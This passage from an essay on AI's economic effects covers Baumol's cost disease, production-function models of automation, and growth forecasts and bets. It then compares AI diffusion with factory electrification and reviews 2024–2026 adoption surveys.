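A more informative test would compare people who use an AI with the same AI working alone. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that he treats its system as another professional who helps him improve his own predictions. He thinks human judgment is still better over periods of years. If people like him keep improving on the AI's answers, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is right in substance as well as wording. But team members contribute nothing to the forecast if their team does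 best by accepting those answers unchanged.

The reply about tools also applies to the persuasion experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human persuaders' messages. Since the coached debaters tied with an AI that wrote at their speed, they mainly lacked speed, which an AI assistant could supply. But a campaign that had such an assistant would have little reason to pay a debater too.

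A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch's system costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A town council could therefore buy a hundred forecasts about a proposed new school for a few hundred dollars instead of $1 million. But many of these would have to be conditional forecasts, and AI has not yet matched the best humans at those.

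## Markets: how slow tasks hold back growth

A town can use cheap forecasts to plan a new school, but it still has to pay for land and builders, and then for teachers every year. Similarly, as AI makes some tasks very cheap, an economy's total output depends more and more on the tasks AI has not changed.

### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967, the economist William Baumol described how slow tasks hold back growth. To adapt an example from Dominic Coey (2025), suppose an economy has 100 workers and produces only houses and computer programs. Each worker makes one house or one program a year, and people want one program for every house, so 50 workers build and 50 write code. Then a new tool lets each programmer write ten times as many programs. Nine programmers can now keep up with 91 builders, and output rises from 50 of each product to about 91. A second tenfold improvement raises it only to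 99. However good the tool becomes, output cannot exceed 100 of each, because 100 workers can build at most 100 houses.

The first improvement also changes prices. Builders could become programmers, so employers have to pay both the same wage, and a house now costs ten times as much as a program. Houses' share of spending rises from half to 91 percent. This is an example of the *Baumol effect*, or *cost disease*, in which work that does not become more productive grows relatively more expensive and absorbs a rising share of income. *AI anxiety*, from Faster, Please!, predicts that AI will shift spending in this way towards health care, education and other services that depend on people's time.

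As Coey points out, Baumol's conclusion that growth would die out depended on the assumption that people want the two products in fixed proportions. If they would accept smaller houses in exchange for more software, output could rise further. How much further depends on the elasticity of substitution.

### The production function

Economists often treat an economy as a long list of tasks and combine them with a *constant-elasticity production function*:

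Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output, Yᵢ is how much of task i gets done, αᵢ is that task's weight, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

When σ is 0.5, both exponents in the formula are −1. For an economy with two equally important groups of tasks, A and B, the formula becomes Y = 1/(0.5/A + 0.5/B). If A and B both start at 1, output is 1. If B stays at 1, increasing A to 10 raises output to 1.82, and increasing A to 100 raises it to 1.98. Output stays below 2 however large A becomes. This is the same calculation as Amdahl's law for a process that spends half its time on each of two steps.

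Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, derive a general rule. Suppose that tasks accounting for a share s of the economy's costs become limitlessly productive, while the amount done of every other task stays the same. Output is then multiplied by (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)), which gives these results:

| Share of tasks made limitlessly productive | σ = 0 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 | σ = 1 |
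|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | no limit |
| One third | 1 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 | no limit |
| 50% | 1 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 | no limit |
| 90% | 1 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 | no limit |
| 99% | 1 | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0, the scarcest task determines output, so improving the others doesn't raise it. If the elasticity is 1, enough of one task can make up for any shortage of another. This is hard to believe for a hospital, where unlimited paperwork would have to make up for having almost no nurses.

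Both sides of the debate can use this formula. At an elasticity of 0.5, output doubles whenever the remaining share of tasks halves. Automating the first half of the economy doubles output, and so does raising the automated share from 98 to 99 percent. Forecasters who expect AI to stall at half of all tasks will predict a modest gain, while those who expect it to reach 99 percent will predict a hundredfold gain. If AI automates every task, the formula no longer limits output.

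The table assumes that people whose tasks AI takes over do not move to other work. If they do, and are equally good at it, the gain is multiplied by a further 1/(1−s). At an elasticity of 0.5, automating half of all tasks then multiplies output by 4, and automating 90 percent multiplies it by 100. This extra factor explains why output doubled in the example of houses and programs, even though the elasticity there was 0. A programmer cannot quickly become a nurse, so the table is a better guide to the first few years of rapid automation, and the larger figures are a better guide to later years.

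### Weak links in the American economy

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2019. They found that essential tasks that resist automation could hold back growth even if machines did nearly everything else, but growth could explode if AI fully automated both production and research. Jones and Tonetti call the tasks that limit output *weak links*. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

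Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Software makes up about 2 percent of the American economy, so limitless productivity at everything software does would raise output by less than 1 percent. They assume that mental work a person could do remotely at a computer makes up a third of the economy. If AI did all of it with limitless productivity, output would rise by just under a fifth.

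Spending on computers is one piece of evidence for a low elasticity. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, businesses should spend a growing share of their income on it as it gets cheaper. The share of American business income that pays for computers rose to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3 percent. Studies of how easily machines in general replace workers mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the figure for tasks should be lower still. All of this evidence comes from machines that needed people to operate them, so it may not hold for AI that can do a whole job.

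Jones and Tonetti also estimated that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, the country would have lost at least 87 percent of its productivity growth up to 2023, even if machines had improved just as much. Most of the gain came from using fast-improving machines for more tasks. But they relied on ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated and when. By their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the gap falls to 0.1 percentage points.

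They then ran two simulations of the future. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of American business. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate. In the second, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030, approaches 10 percent by 2040 and becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy could grow infinitely fast, so the infinite growth only shows where the model stops being useful.

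In the first simulation, Jones and Tonetti tried three assumptions about the last few tasks: that machines eventually do them all, that people always do 3 percent of them, or that the human share shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Growth eventually explodes in the first case and falls to a very low rate in the second, but for 75 years the three paths are indistinguishable. We therefore could not tell from decades of ordinary growth, or from a slow acceleration, whether an explosion was coming.

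Jones thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era while adding only modestly to growth in the medium term, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). He also warns that weak links may make the dangers arrive sooner. AI that is superhuman only at software could add little to total output, but someone could use it to hack the financial system. Damage to one essential link can stop everything that depends on it.

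Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) finds much of this sensible but predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because it expects automation to happen sooner than Jones assumes. The timing of automation is an input to the model, so the formula cannot settle this disagreement.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu published the best-known low estimate in 2024, the year he won the Nobel prize in economics. He divides each job into tasks, as Liang Jie (2026) explains in an essay on the Chinese site Huxiu. An accountant, for instance, keeps books, files taxes and talks to clients, and AI may take over only some of these tasks. Under *Hulten's theorem*, the gain for the whole economy is the share of tasks affected times the average cost saving on them.

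According to the website Price of Thinking, Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect about a fifth of tasks and that firms would find it profitable to automate about a quarter of those, or 5 percent of the economy's work. He estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, which implies that it lowers the cost of this work by about 13 percent. *AI's phony war?*, published by Faster, Please!, puts the gain at about 0.07 percentage points a year. American productivity has usually grown by 1 to 1.5 percent a year, so a gain this small would be hard to detect.

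Acemoglu's estimate depends heavily on its inputs. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and got 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times his figure.

Critics object that both inputs describe AI at a fixed level of ability. If AI keeps improving, it can do more tasks and save more on each. Suppose that by the end of the decade firms could profitably use AI for 30 percent of all work and save 40 percent of its cost. The gain would be 12 percent, 18 times Acemoglu's figure. In an article reposted in BrothersJudd Blog's *Subtracting Labor and Energy Costs…* (2026), Benjamin Verschuere and Angus Cameron similarly argue that economists' models concentrate on what AI can do now and neglect how fast it spreads and how much of each job it can eventually reach. Their own model predicts about $2 trillion of extra output in the long run and the loss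 of about 20 million American jobs, a large effect but far from explosive growth.

Acemoglu's method is reliable for small changes. It requires no elasticity, because a small saving hardly alters what people spend their money on. Since it relies on spending patterns staying nearly the same, it cannot describe an economy in which machines do most of the work.

### When AI can replace workers

If AI could do almost any job, firms could use their output to buy more AI workers as well as more machines. Erdil and Besiroglu give three arguments that explosive growth would follow.

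The first concerns returns to scale. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as Y = A × K^β, where A is the level of technology, K is the stock of machines, including AI workers, and β describes how much output rises as that stock grows. By the American estimate they use, doubling research effort eventually multiplies technology by 2^0.32, so doubling spending on both machines and research multiplies output by 2^(β+0.32). If β is above 0.68, output more than doubles, so the economy can afford to more than double its spending in the next round, and growth speeds up. For example, output rises 2.17-fold if β is 0.8, but only 1.89-fold if β is 0.6, in which case growth slows down. Erdil and Besiroglu think the true value is probably close to 1, since a second copy of every factory should produce as much as the first.

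Their second argument does not depend on technological progress. If an economy saves 20 percent of its output and invests it well, growth exceeds 30 percent a year as long as the hardware for one AI worker costs less than about $15,000. If it saves 40 percent, the limit rises to about $40,000. Their central, brain-based estimate of the actual cost is also about $15,000. This is too close to the limit to give much confidence either way, though hardware prices have been falling.

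The third argument is that automation could happen quickly. In the production function with an elasticity of 0.5, output would rise tenfold if AI became limitlessly productive at 90 percent of tasks. That is growth of 26 percent a year if the rise takes ten years, or 8 percent a year if it takes thirty. Unlike the other two kinds of growth, this one ends when the automation is complete. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds that widespread automation leads to explosive growth this century.

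Epoch AI later built a larger model called GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous). It connects spending on chips and research to the share of tasks AI can do, and that share to economic growth. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) were surprised by how early growth accelerated in the model. Growth could exceed 20 percent a year when AI could do only 30 percent of tasks, and it passed 30 percent a year when AI could do 50 to 70 percent of them.

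Slow tasks hold back output less in GATE than in Jones and Tonetti's model. GATE's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.61. By the formula in the table, making 90 percent of tasks infinitely productive would multiply output by about 35 at that elasticity, compared with 2.7 at an elasticity of 0.3. But Potlogea and Ho found that even much stricter settings did not usually prevent a large acceleration in growth.

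The other reason for the high growth rates is the speed of automation. With an elasticity of 0.61, making 30 percent of tasks limitlessly productive multiplies output by 1.73. Output would grow 20 percent a year if this took three years, but less than 3 percent a year if it took twenty. Automation is fast in GATE because the model assumes enormous investment. Its recommended spending on AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, which is 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres and about a quarter of world output.

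Potlogea and Ho see this gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It is at least as good a reason to doubt the GATE model, which leaves out the time firms take to adopt a technology and the robots needed for manual work. They acknowledge both omissions and consider the model's default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. When they added cautious investors, developers who capture only part of the benefit and workers who cannot change tasks, growth was still 12 percent a year once AI could do 40 percent of tasks. GATE also omits things that would speed growth up, such as general technological progress outside AI. Potlogea and Ho conclude that nobody should be nearly certain that growth will or won't be explosive.

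### Scarce inputs, leisure and human company

Even if AI replaced every worker, some inputs would still be scarce. Suppose land and other inputs that nobody can manufacture now receive a tenth of all income, and the elasticity of substitution between these and all other inputs is 0.5. Output could then rise at most tenfold until people found ways to use the scarce inputs better. An economy growing at 30 percent a year would take nearly nine years to reach that limit. Scarce inputs would rule out explosive growth altogether only if they received a much larger share of income or were much harder to replace.

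People might also work less as their incomes rise. Faster, Please! cites the economist Dietrich Vollrath, who points out that richer societies have chosen shorter working weeks and earlier retirement. If output per hour doubles and people cut their hours by a fifth, output rises by 60 percent instead of 100. How much this objection matters depends on how far automation has gone, since working a fifth less can reduce output by a fifth when human work is the bottleneck but has no effect on output when AI does everything.

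Some services might keep people employed even if machines could provide them. Alex Imas, an economist who directs research on the economics of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, places these in the *relational sector*. He defines it in Patel's interview *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* as goods and services whose value depends partly on a human being's involvement. A ballet audience may want to see a person dance, however well a robot could do it. As other things become cheap, the Baumol effect would shift more spending towards such work.

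The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, wondered whether services that people provide to one another could ever make up a large part of an economy in which machines build factories and do research. These services could account for most of what people spend without limiting how many factories the machines build. GDP growth might then depend on how statisticians weigh an expensive ballet ticket against thousands of nearly free goods.

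### Fifteen percent by 2033

In August 2026 five people bet on whether fast growth would arrive soon. AI insiders had been predicting very high rates. Amodei spoke of 10 to 15 percent a year, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas advised people to expect years in the 2030s in which the economy doubles. The economist Benjamin Moll proposed a bet in a post on X, and the philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggested terms.

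*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) is a published agreement about real GDP per person in the United States. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, the figure is at least 15 percent above the highest level recorded a year or more earlier. If that earlier peak was $70,000, GDP per person would have to reach $80,500. Because the comparison is with the peak, a rebound from a recession does not count by itself. The agreement also counts only humans as people, in case official statistics ever include AI systems in the population.

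MacAskill bet $10,000 on fast growth, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet $25,000 each. Moll bet $40,000 against it, and Andrew Ho bet $200,000. At these four-to-one odds, a bet on fast growth breaks even on average if the chance of fast growth is 20 percent. Moll and Ho presumably think the chance is lower, and the other three think it is higher. The stakes rise with inflation, and if MacAskill wins, Moll will pay a charity of MacAskill's choice that works on AI safety or similar risks. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sided with Moll but considered the disagreement genuine.

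MacAskill would lose the bet even in the faster of Jones and Tonetti's simulations, where growth is still below 10 percent in 2033. He would also lose if explosive growth began in 2035. The bet is therefore more a test of whether fast growth comes soon than of whether weak links can hold it back permanently.

An earlier bet set a higher bar but allowed more time. Matthew Barnett bet Ted Sanders that world output or world energy consumption would exceed its previous peak by 30 percent in a single year before 2043, as described in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*. The energy condition may help if GDP becomes a poor measure. Trammell argues in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that the future with slower measured growth could often be the more prosperous one, even though richer countries today have higher GDP.

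Moll explained his doubts a month after the bet, in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026). He and Imas expect AI capabilities to keep exploding, but consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, and stress how uncertain it is.

They recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time sounds like a lot, but it takes growth of only 4.7 percent a year. Growth of 16.6 percent would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This is a useful check on casual predictions, but it doesn't refute someone who has a specific reason to expect a tenfold rise.

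Their main argument is that double-digit growth requires five things at once. First, AI has to automate work quickly across the whole economy. Second, people have to keep spending heavily on what it automates, so that messy jobs, human services and scarce materials do not take over their budgets. Third, someone has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest in producing it. Fourth, AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of the value. Fifth, AI has to speed up technological progress by automating research.

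If each condition had an independent 70 percent chance, the chance of all five would be about 17 percent. But the conditions are connected. AI good enough to automate research would probably automate much other work too, which makes the joint chance higher. The fifth condition may not be necessary, since in Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument, explosive growth requires no technological progress. The spending condition is harder to dismiss because it is the Baumol effect itself, which grows stronger as automated goods become cheaper.

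### What economists and AI researchers expect

Published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026). Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) draws on forecasts collected by the economist Tom Cunningham. Almost all the economists expect AI to add less than 3 points a year, while the AI insiders expect much more, in some cases 30.

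Ezra Karger and colleagues found a much smaller gap when they put the same questions to economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. In their survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, published in March 2026, the median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5 percent a year. Official and private forecasters typically predicted 2 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run.

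The groups differed more in a scenario where AI progresses rapidly and surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks. Klement reports in *How fast is AI going to develop?* that only the AI specialists expected growth above 4 percent in this scenario. So even if AI advanced as fast as the specialists predict, most economists would still expect far less growth than the specialists do. Some economists told the Forecasting Research Institute that no developed economy had ever sustained double-digit growth. Others mentioned the years it takes to build power plants, data centres and robot factories.

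The survey and the published forecasts probably differ because they come from different people. People who write essays about AI and growth tend to have striking views, and company leaders may benefit from optimistic ones. But the survey included only 27 people from the AI industry, along with 69 economists, so it may not represent the industry well.

Debate has done little to bring the two groups closer. In a 2022 tournament that Asterisk describes, 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts estimated the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in at least one year before 2100. The superforecasters' median was 5 percent and the experts' was 25 percent. Participants then read each other's arguments and could win rewards for predicting the other side's answers. Afterwards, the superforecasters' median fell to 2.5 percent, while the experts' did not change. In a follow-up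 study, 22 people with opposing views on AI spent between 20 and 80 hours learning to summarise the other side's arguments to that side's satisfaction, but their views did not converge.

In an Asterisk essay, a sceptic of explosive growth calls the arguments on both sides weak. Jones and Tonetti's model, for example, yields explosive growth under some assumptions and ordinary growth under others, so readers can keep whichever expectation they started with. Two of those assumptions can be measured: how quickly firms hand new tasks to AI, and whether spending then shifts to the tasks people still do.

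## Markets: adoption, organisations and competition

How quickly firms hand tasks to AI depends on *diffusion*, the spread of an invention into products, habits and organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades for AI, as it did for earlier technologies of similar importance.

### From a model to a changed industry

Narayanan and Kapoor's four stages are methods, products, early adoption and adaptation. In his July 2026 keynote, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan illustrated these stages with software engineering, which adopted AI earlier than most fields.

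The methods are language models that can write code, which Narayanan agrees are improving rapidly. He and Kapoor think herding can slow this stage, because researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect others. In a passage that the AI Futures Project quotes, they point to the decades when the field sidelined neural networks, the technique behind today's models.

Programmers almost always use models through products such as coding agents, which let a model open files, run programs and correct what fails. The main obstacle at this stage is reliability. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete a 100-step task without a mistake 37 percent of the time, unless it notices its errors and fixes them. Test scores are a poor guide to reliability. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* give the example of AI passing the bar exam, although answering exam questions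 is not a lawyer's job.

In May 2026 Google reported that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $917. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out in *AI as Normal Technology* that the prompt was many thousands of lines long, and that Google had released neither the prompt nor the code. They still counted the experiment as part of the growing evidence that agents can work on some tasks for very long periods without getting stuck. A customer would also need to know how often such runs fail.

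Early adoption takes time because people have to learn how to use a product well. Many programmers began with "vibe coding", describing what they wanted and accepting whatever the AI wrote. They have since developed more careful methods for software that other people depend on. Some of the delay also comes from the product itself. OpenAI added "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, to ChatGPT, but almost a year later fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on any given day, according to AI as Normal Technology. Use of these models rose dramatically after OpenAI made ChatGPT pick the model automatically.

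Adaptation means changing organisations, laws and whole industries. Narayanan says it takes decades and "has not really started yet", even in software. He speculates that if agents learn to write programs of ten million lines without serious flaws, billions of people will no longer need to share the same program. Each team could have its own, and businesses might write their own software instead of buying it. Thousands of firms would then have to change what they buy and whom they employ. Laws and public institutions can take even longer to change. American air traffic control, for instance, still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, despite the obvious drawbacks.

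### How factories took up electricity

Narayanan's estimate that adaptation will take decades comes largely from the electrification of factories. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes 19th-century factories in which one steam engine turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was in use.

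From the 1880s, some factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. Others later gave each group of machines its own motor, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so even the largest savings lowered total costs by less than 1 percent.

The larger gain came from giving every machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, and with no shafts overhead they could install cranes to move heavy parts. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had risen by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The manufacturers who spoke at technical meetings were probably the most successful, so these figures may overstate the usual gain.

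Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power for American factory machinery in 1899, 25 percent in 1909 and 78 percent in 1929. Output per hour of factory work rose by only 12 percent between 1909 and 1919, then by 72 percent in the next ten years. The timing fits the view that factories gained most after they had reorganised, although other things also changed in the 1920s.

The economic historian Paul David (1990) made the slow electrification of factories famous. In a passage quoted in *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, he attributed the delay to "the unprofitability of replacing still serviceable manufacturing plants". Suppose an electric factory costs $100,000 to build, a steam-powered one costs $90,000, and the electric one saves $8,000 a year. Someone building a new factory recovers the extra $10,000 in 15 months, but someone who already owns a working steam factory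 has to spend the full $100,000 and takes twelve and a half years to recover it.

More recent research suggests that much of the delay had a simpler cause, which was that many factories lacked access to cheap electricity. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) studied American manufacturing from 1890 to 1940. Early power lines could not carry electricity far at a reasonable cost, so a factory's access to cheap power depended on whether a hydroelectric plant was nearby. The paper tested whether the productivity gap between industries that needed a lot of power and those that needed little grew faster within 70 kilometres of such a plant than elsewhere.

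Near the power plants, output per worker in power-intensive industries had risen 4 percent relative to other industries by 1900 and about 11 percent by 1920. When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared industries across all the places they studied, the gains did not appear until 1930. Factories with cheap electricity also reorganised within about ten years. They used more machinery per worker, employed fewer craftsmen and more production workers, and divided the work into more kinds of job. The researchers conclude that the main barrier was the price or absence of electricity, not the need to reorganise.

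Individual factories could change faster still. In 1893 a new textile mill in Columbia, South Carolina, could not use the river's power directly because the bank was too steep. A General Electric salesman proposed seventeen electric motors, mounted on the ceiling to save floor space. Each would be at least six times as powerful as any motor of that type the company had built. His bid was the most expensive, but the owners accepted it, and the motors were running by 1894. *Gains from factory electrification*, a study of North Carolina between 1905 and 1926, found that factories that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not.

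The 40 years in Narayanan's comparison therefore include a long wait for cheap power as well as the time needed to reorganise. AI reaches any office with an internet connection, so firms do not have to wait for a power line. For many tasks they may instead be waiting for AI to become reliable enough, which could happen quickly. This weakens the case that AI will take as long as electricity did. But it doesn't show that a whole economy can reorganise within a few years, since even the factories with cheap power took about a decade.

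Narayanan also says that electric utilities did not work out how to reorganise factories, and that AI companies cannot do all the equivalent work either. The Columbia mill is a partial exception, because the firm that sold the motors also designed the layout. OpenAI now does something similar by sending engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere.

### How far adoption had got by 2026

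In August 2024, about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI. Narayanan and Kapoor stress that this use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports newer results from a quarterly survey of working-age Americans. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the figures for hours from the same survey.

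| American workers | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use generative AI for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Share of all work hours in which it assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Share of all work hours it saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The survey's 4.1 percent for 2024 is higher than the range Narayanan and Kapoor quote, so growth since then has to be measured using the survey's figures alone. The share of work hours assisted by AI rose by about 28 percent a year. At that rate, it will reach half of all work hours in a little over eight years. If it instead rises by the same number of percentage points each year, it will take about 35 years. Seven quarters of data are too few to tell which path adoption is on, and much of the disagreement between the camps is about which it will follow.

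Wages make up roughly 60 percent of costs, so saving 2.2 percent of hours is worth about 1.3 percent of output. That is already more than the best-known low forecast, in which Acemoglu expected at most 0.66 percent over ten years. However, workers estimated their own savings, and some may have used the time to rest or do work of little value.

Estimates of how many businesses use AI depend on how use is measured. According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17 and 20 percent of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, and 20 to 23 percent expected to be using it within six months. Earlier figures were much lower, but in November 2025 the bureau broadened its question from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function. Under the old question, adoption had risen by 68 percent in a year,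 which the Federal Reserve (2026) notes was only 3.9 percentage points. Ramp, a corporate card issuer, measures adoption by what businesses pay for. *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* (2026) puts the share at 46.6 percent in January, though the businesses in Ramp's data may not be typical.

Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports that 18 percent of firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025 and that 41 percent of workers used it. The share of firms can understate how many workers have employers that use AI, because it gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, about 37 percent used AI in spring 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. The gap between workers and employers was only five percentage points when the polling company Gallup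 asked employees about both, with 52 percent saying they used AI at work and 47 percent saying their organisation had adopted it, as reported in Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026).

Most of this use is light. Among Americans who use AI at work, 24 percent used it every day in the previous week and 30 percent did not use it at all, according to the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that more than 80 percent of occupations have an adoption rate of at least 20 percent, but less than 3 percent of tasks have an adoption rate of at least 50 percent among the workers who do them.

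There is also little sign of reorganisation. Gallup found early in 2026 that only about one in ten employees at organisations adopting AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there (TechRadar's *Is this the tipping point for AI at work?*). *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reported in November that frequent users spent less time searching and writing, while most saw no change in how they worked with others. Narayanan and Kapoor's account predicts this pattern for early adoption. It also fits a *productivity J-curve*, in which firms spend time and money reorganising before they see a gain, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out.

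Whether AI has spread faster than earlier technologies depends on the starting date used for each. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts from the first mass-market product, which for AI was ChatGPT in late 2022, and finds that Americans adopted AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) counts from the first usable product, which it takes to be the language model GPT-2 in 2019. By that measure, 39 to 45 percent of adults used generative AI after five or six years. Household internet access reached that level in its fifth year, computer ownership in its 22nd and electric service in its 26th. AI therefore looks about as fast as the internet and far faster than electricity. However, a household could try a chatbot for free, but had to buy a computer or have its home wired for electricity.

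ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, which people often cite as evidence of unprecedentedly fast adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this figure counts curious people who tried an app. ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million users, and the social network Threads grew just as fast at first and then disappointed.

Investment has grown much faster than use. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* reports that private investment in American AI rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025. Investors evidently expect something closer to the eight-year path than the 35-year one. The same work cites a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. If AI caused that fall, the effect came well before most firms had reorganised. In May 2026, growth in the economy as a whole was still ordinary and unemployment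 was below 5 percent, as the journalist Derek Thompson noted in an essay that Kapoor discusses.

### The most aggressive adopters

The AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus too much on cautious institutions. Ten years ago, a hospital that wanted software to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had to hold meetings, pay a supplier, connect the program to its records and train its staff. One widely used tool missed two thirds of cases. A doctor can now check a treatment plan with a chatbot in a minute, without asking permission. The group cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year.

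The group expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to set the pace. AI companies face little regulation, know the technology well and can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works. In a survey of government employees, 51 percent said they used AI daily or several times a week. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies, more than a year earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario.

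The boldest users of AI determine how quickly some of its effects arrive, but not all of them. If firms that produce 5 percent of an economy's output double their production with AI and the rest change nothing, total output rises by only 5 percent. Economic growth therefore depends mainly on how widely AI spreads and on the tasks that remain slow. But one armed force that uses AI well can change the balance of power, even if other organisations, such as hospitals, hesitate to adopt it.

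Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026 that criminals can do damage with AI without waiting for any organisation to adopt it. Their timetable of decades therefore applies more to AI's economic benefits than to its misuse, which they hope to limit by strengthening society's defences.

The figures for governments are weaker evidence than they look. An official who uses AI every day may use it only to tidy emails. The $800 million was about a thousandth of one year's American defence budget, and a contract does not show that soldiers rely on the product. The AI Futures Project's most striking example is that White House staff may have used a chatbot to set tariffs in April 2025. The evidence is that several popular models recommended the same odd formula, but the government denies the story. If it is true, a single conversation affected world trade in a way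 that no measure of work hours would have captured.

### Medicine and liability

Medicine is a good test of the claim that workers adopt AI without waiting for their institutions, because it is heavily regulated and errors can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but many used it for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. The AI Futures Project's figure of 76 percent is so much higher that the two surveys must have covered different people or used different questions. Both surveys predate the much stronger models of 2026.

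Doctors seem to use AI informally without their hospitals' involvement, as the AI Futures Project says. But a doctor who asks an AI for a second opinion still makes the decision and remains responsible for it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation to keep it that way. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Narayanan's slides contrast this with projections that the profession will grow for decades. He adds that the reason for this growth does not seem to be any particular skill at which radiologists beat AI.

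Liability puts a price on errors. Suppose an AI that reads scans without a radiologist saves a hospital $20 per scan, and each cancer it misses that a radiologist would have caught costs $1 million in damages. If there is one such miss in every 20,000 scans, the hospital loses $30 per scan on average. At one in 100,000, it gains $10. It breaks even at one in 50,000, so a modest improvement that crosses this threshold could lead hospitals to buy a product they would previously have rejected.

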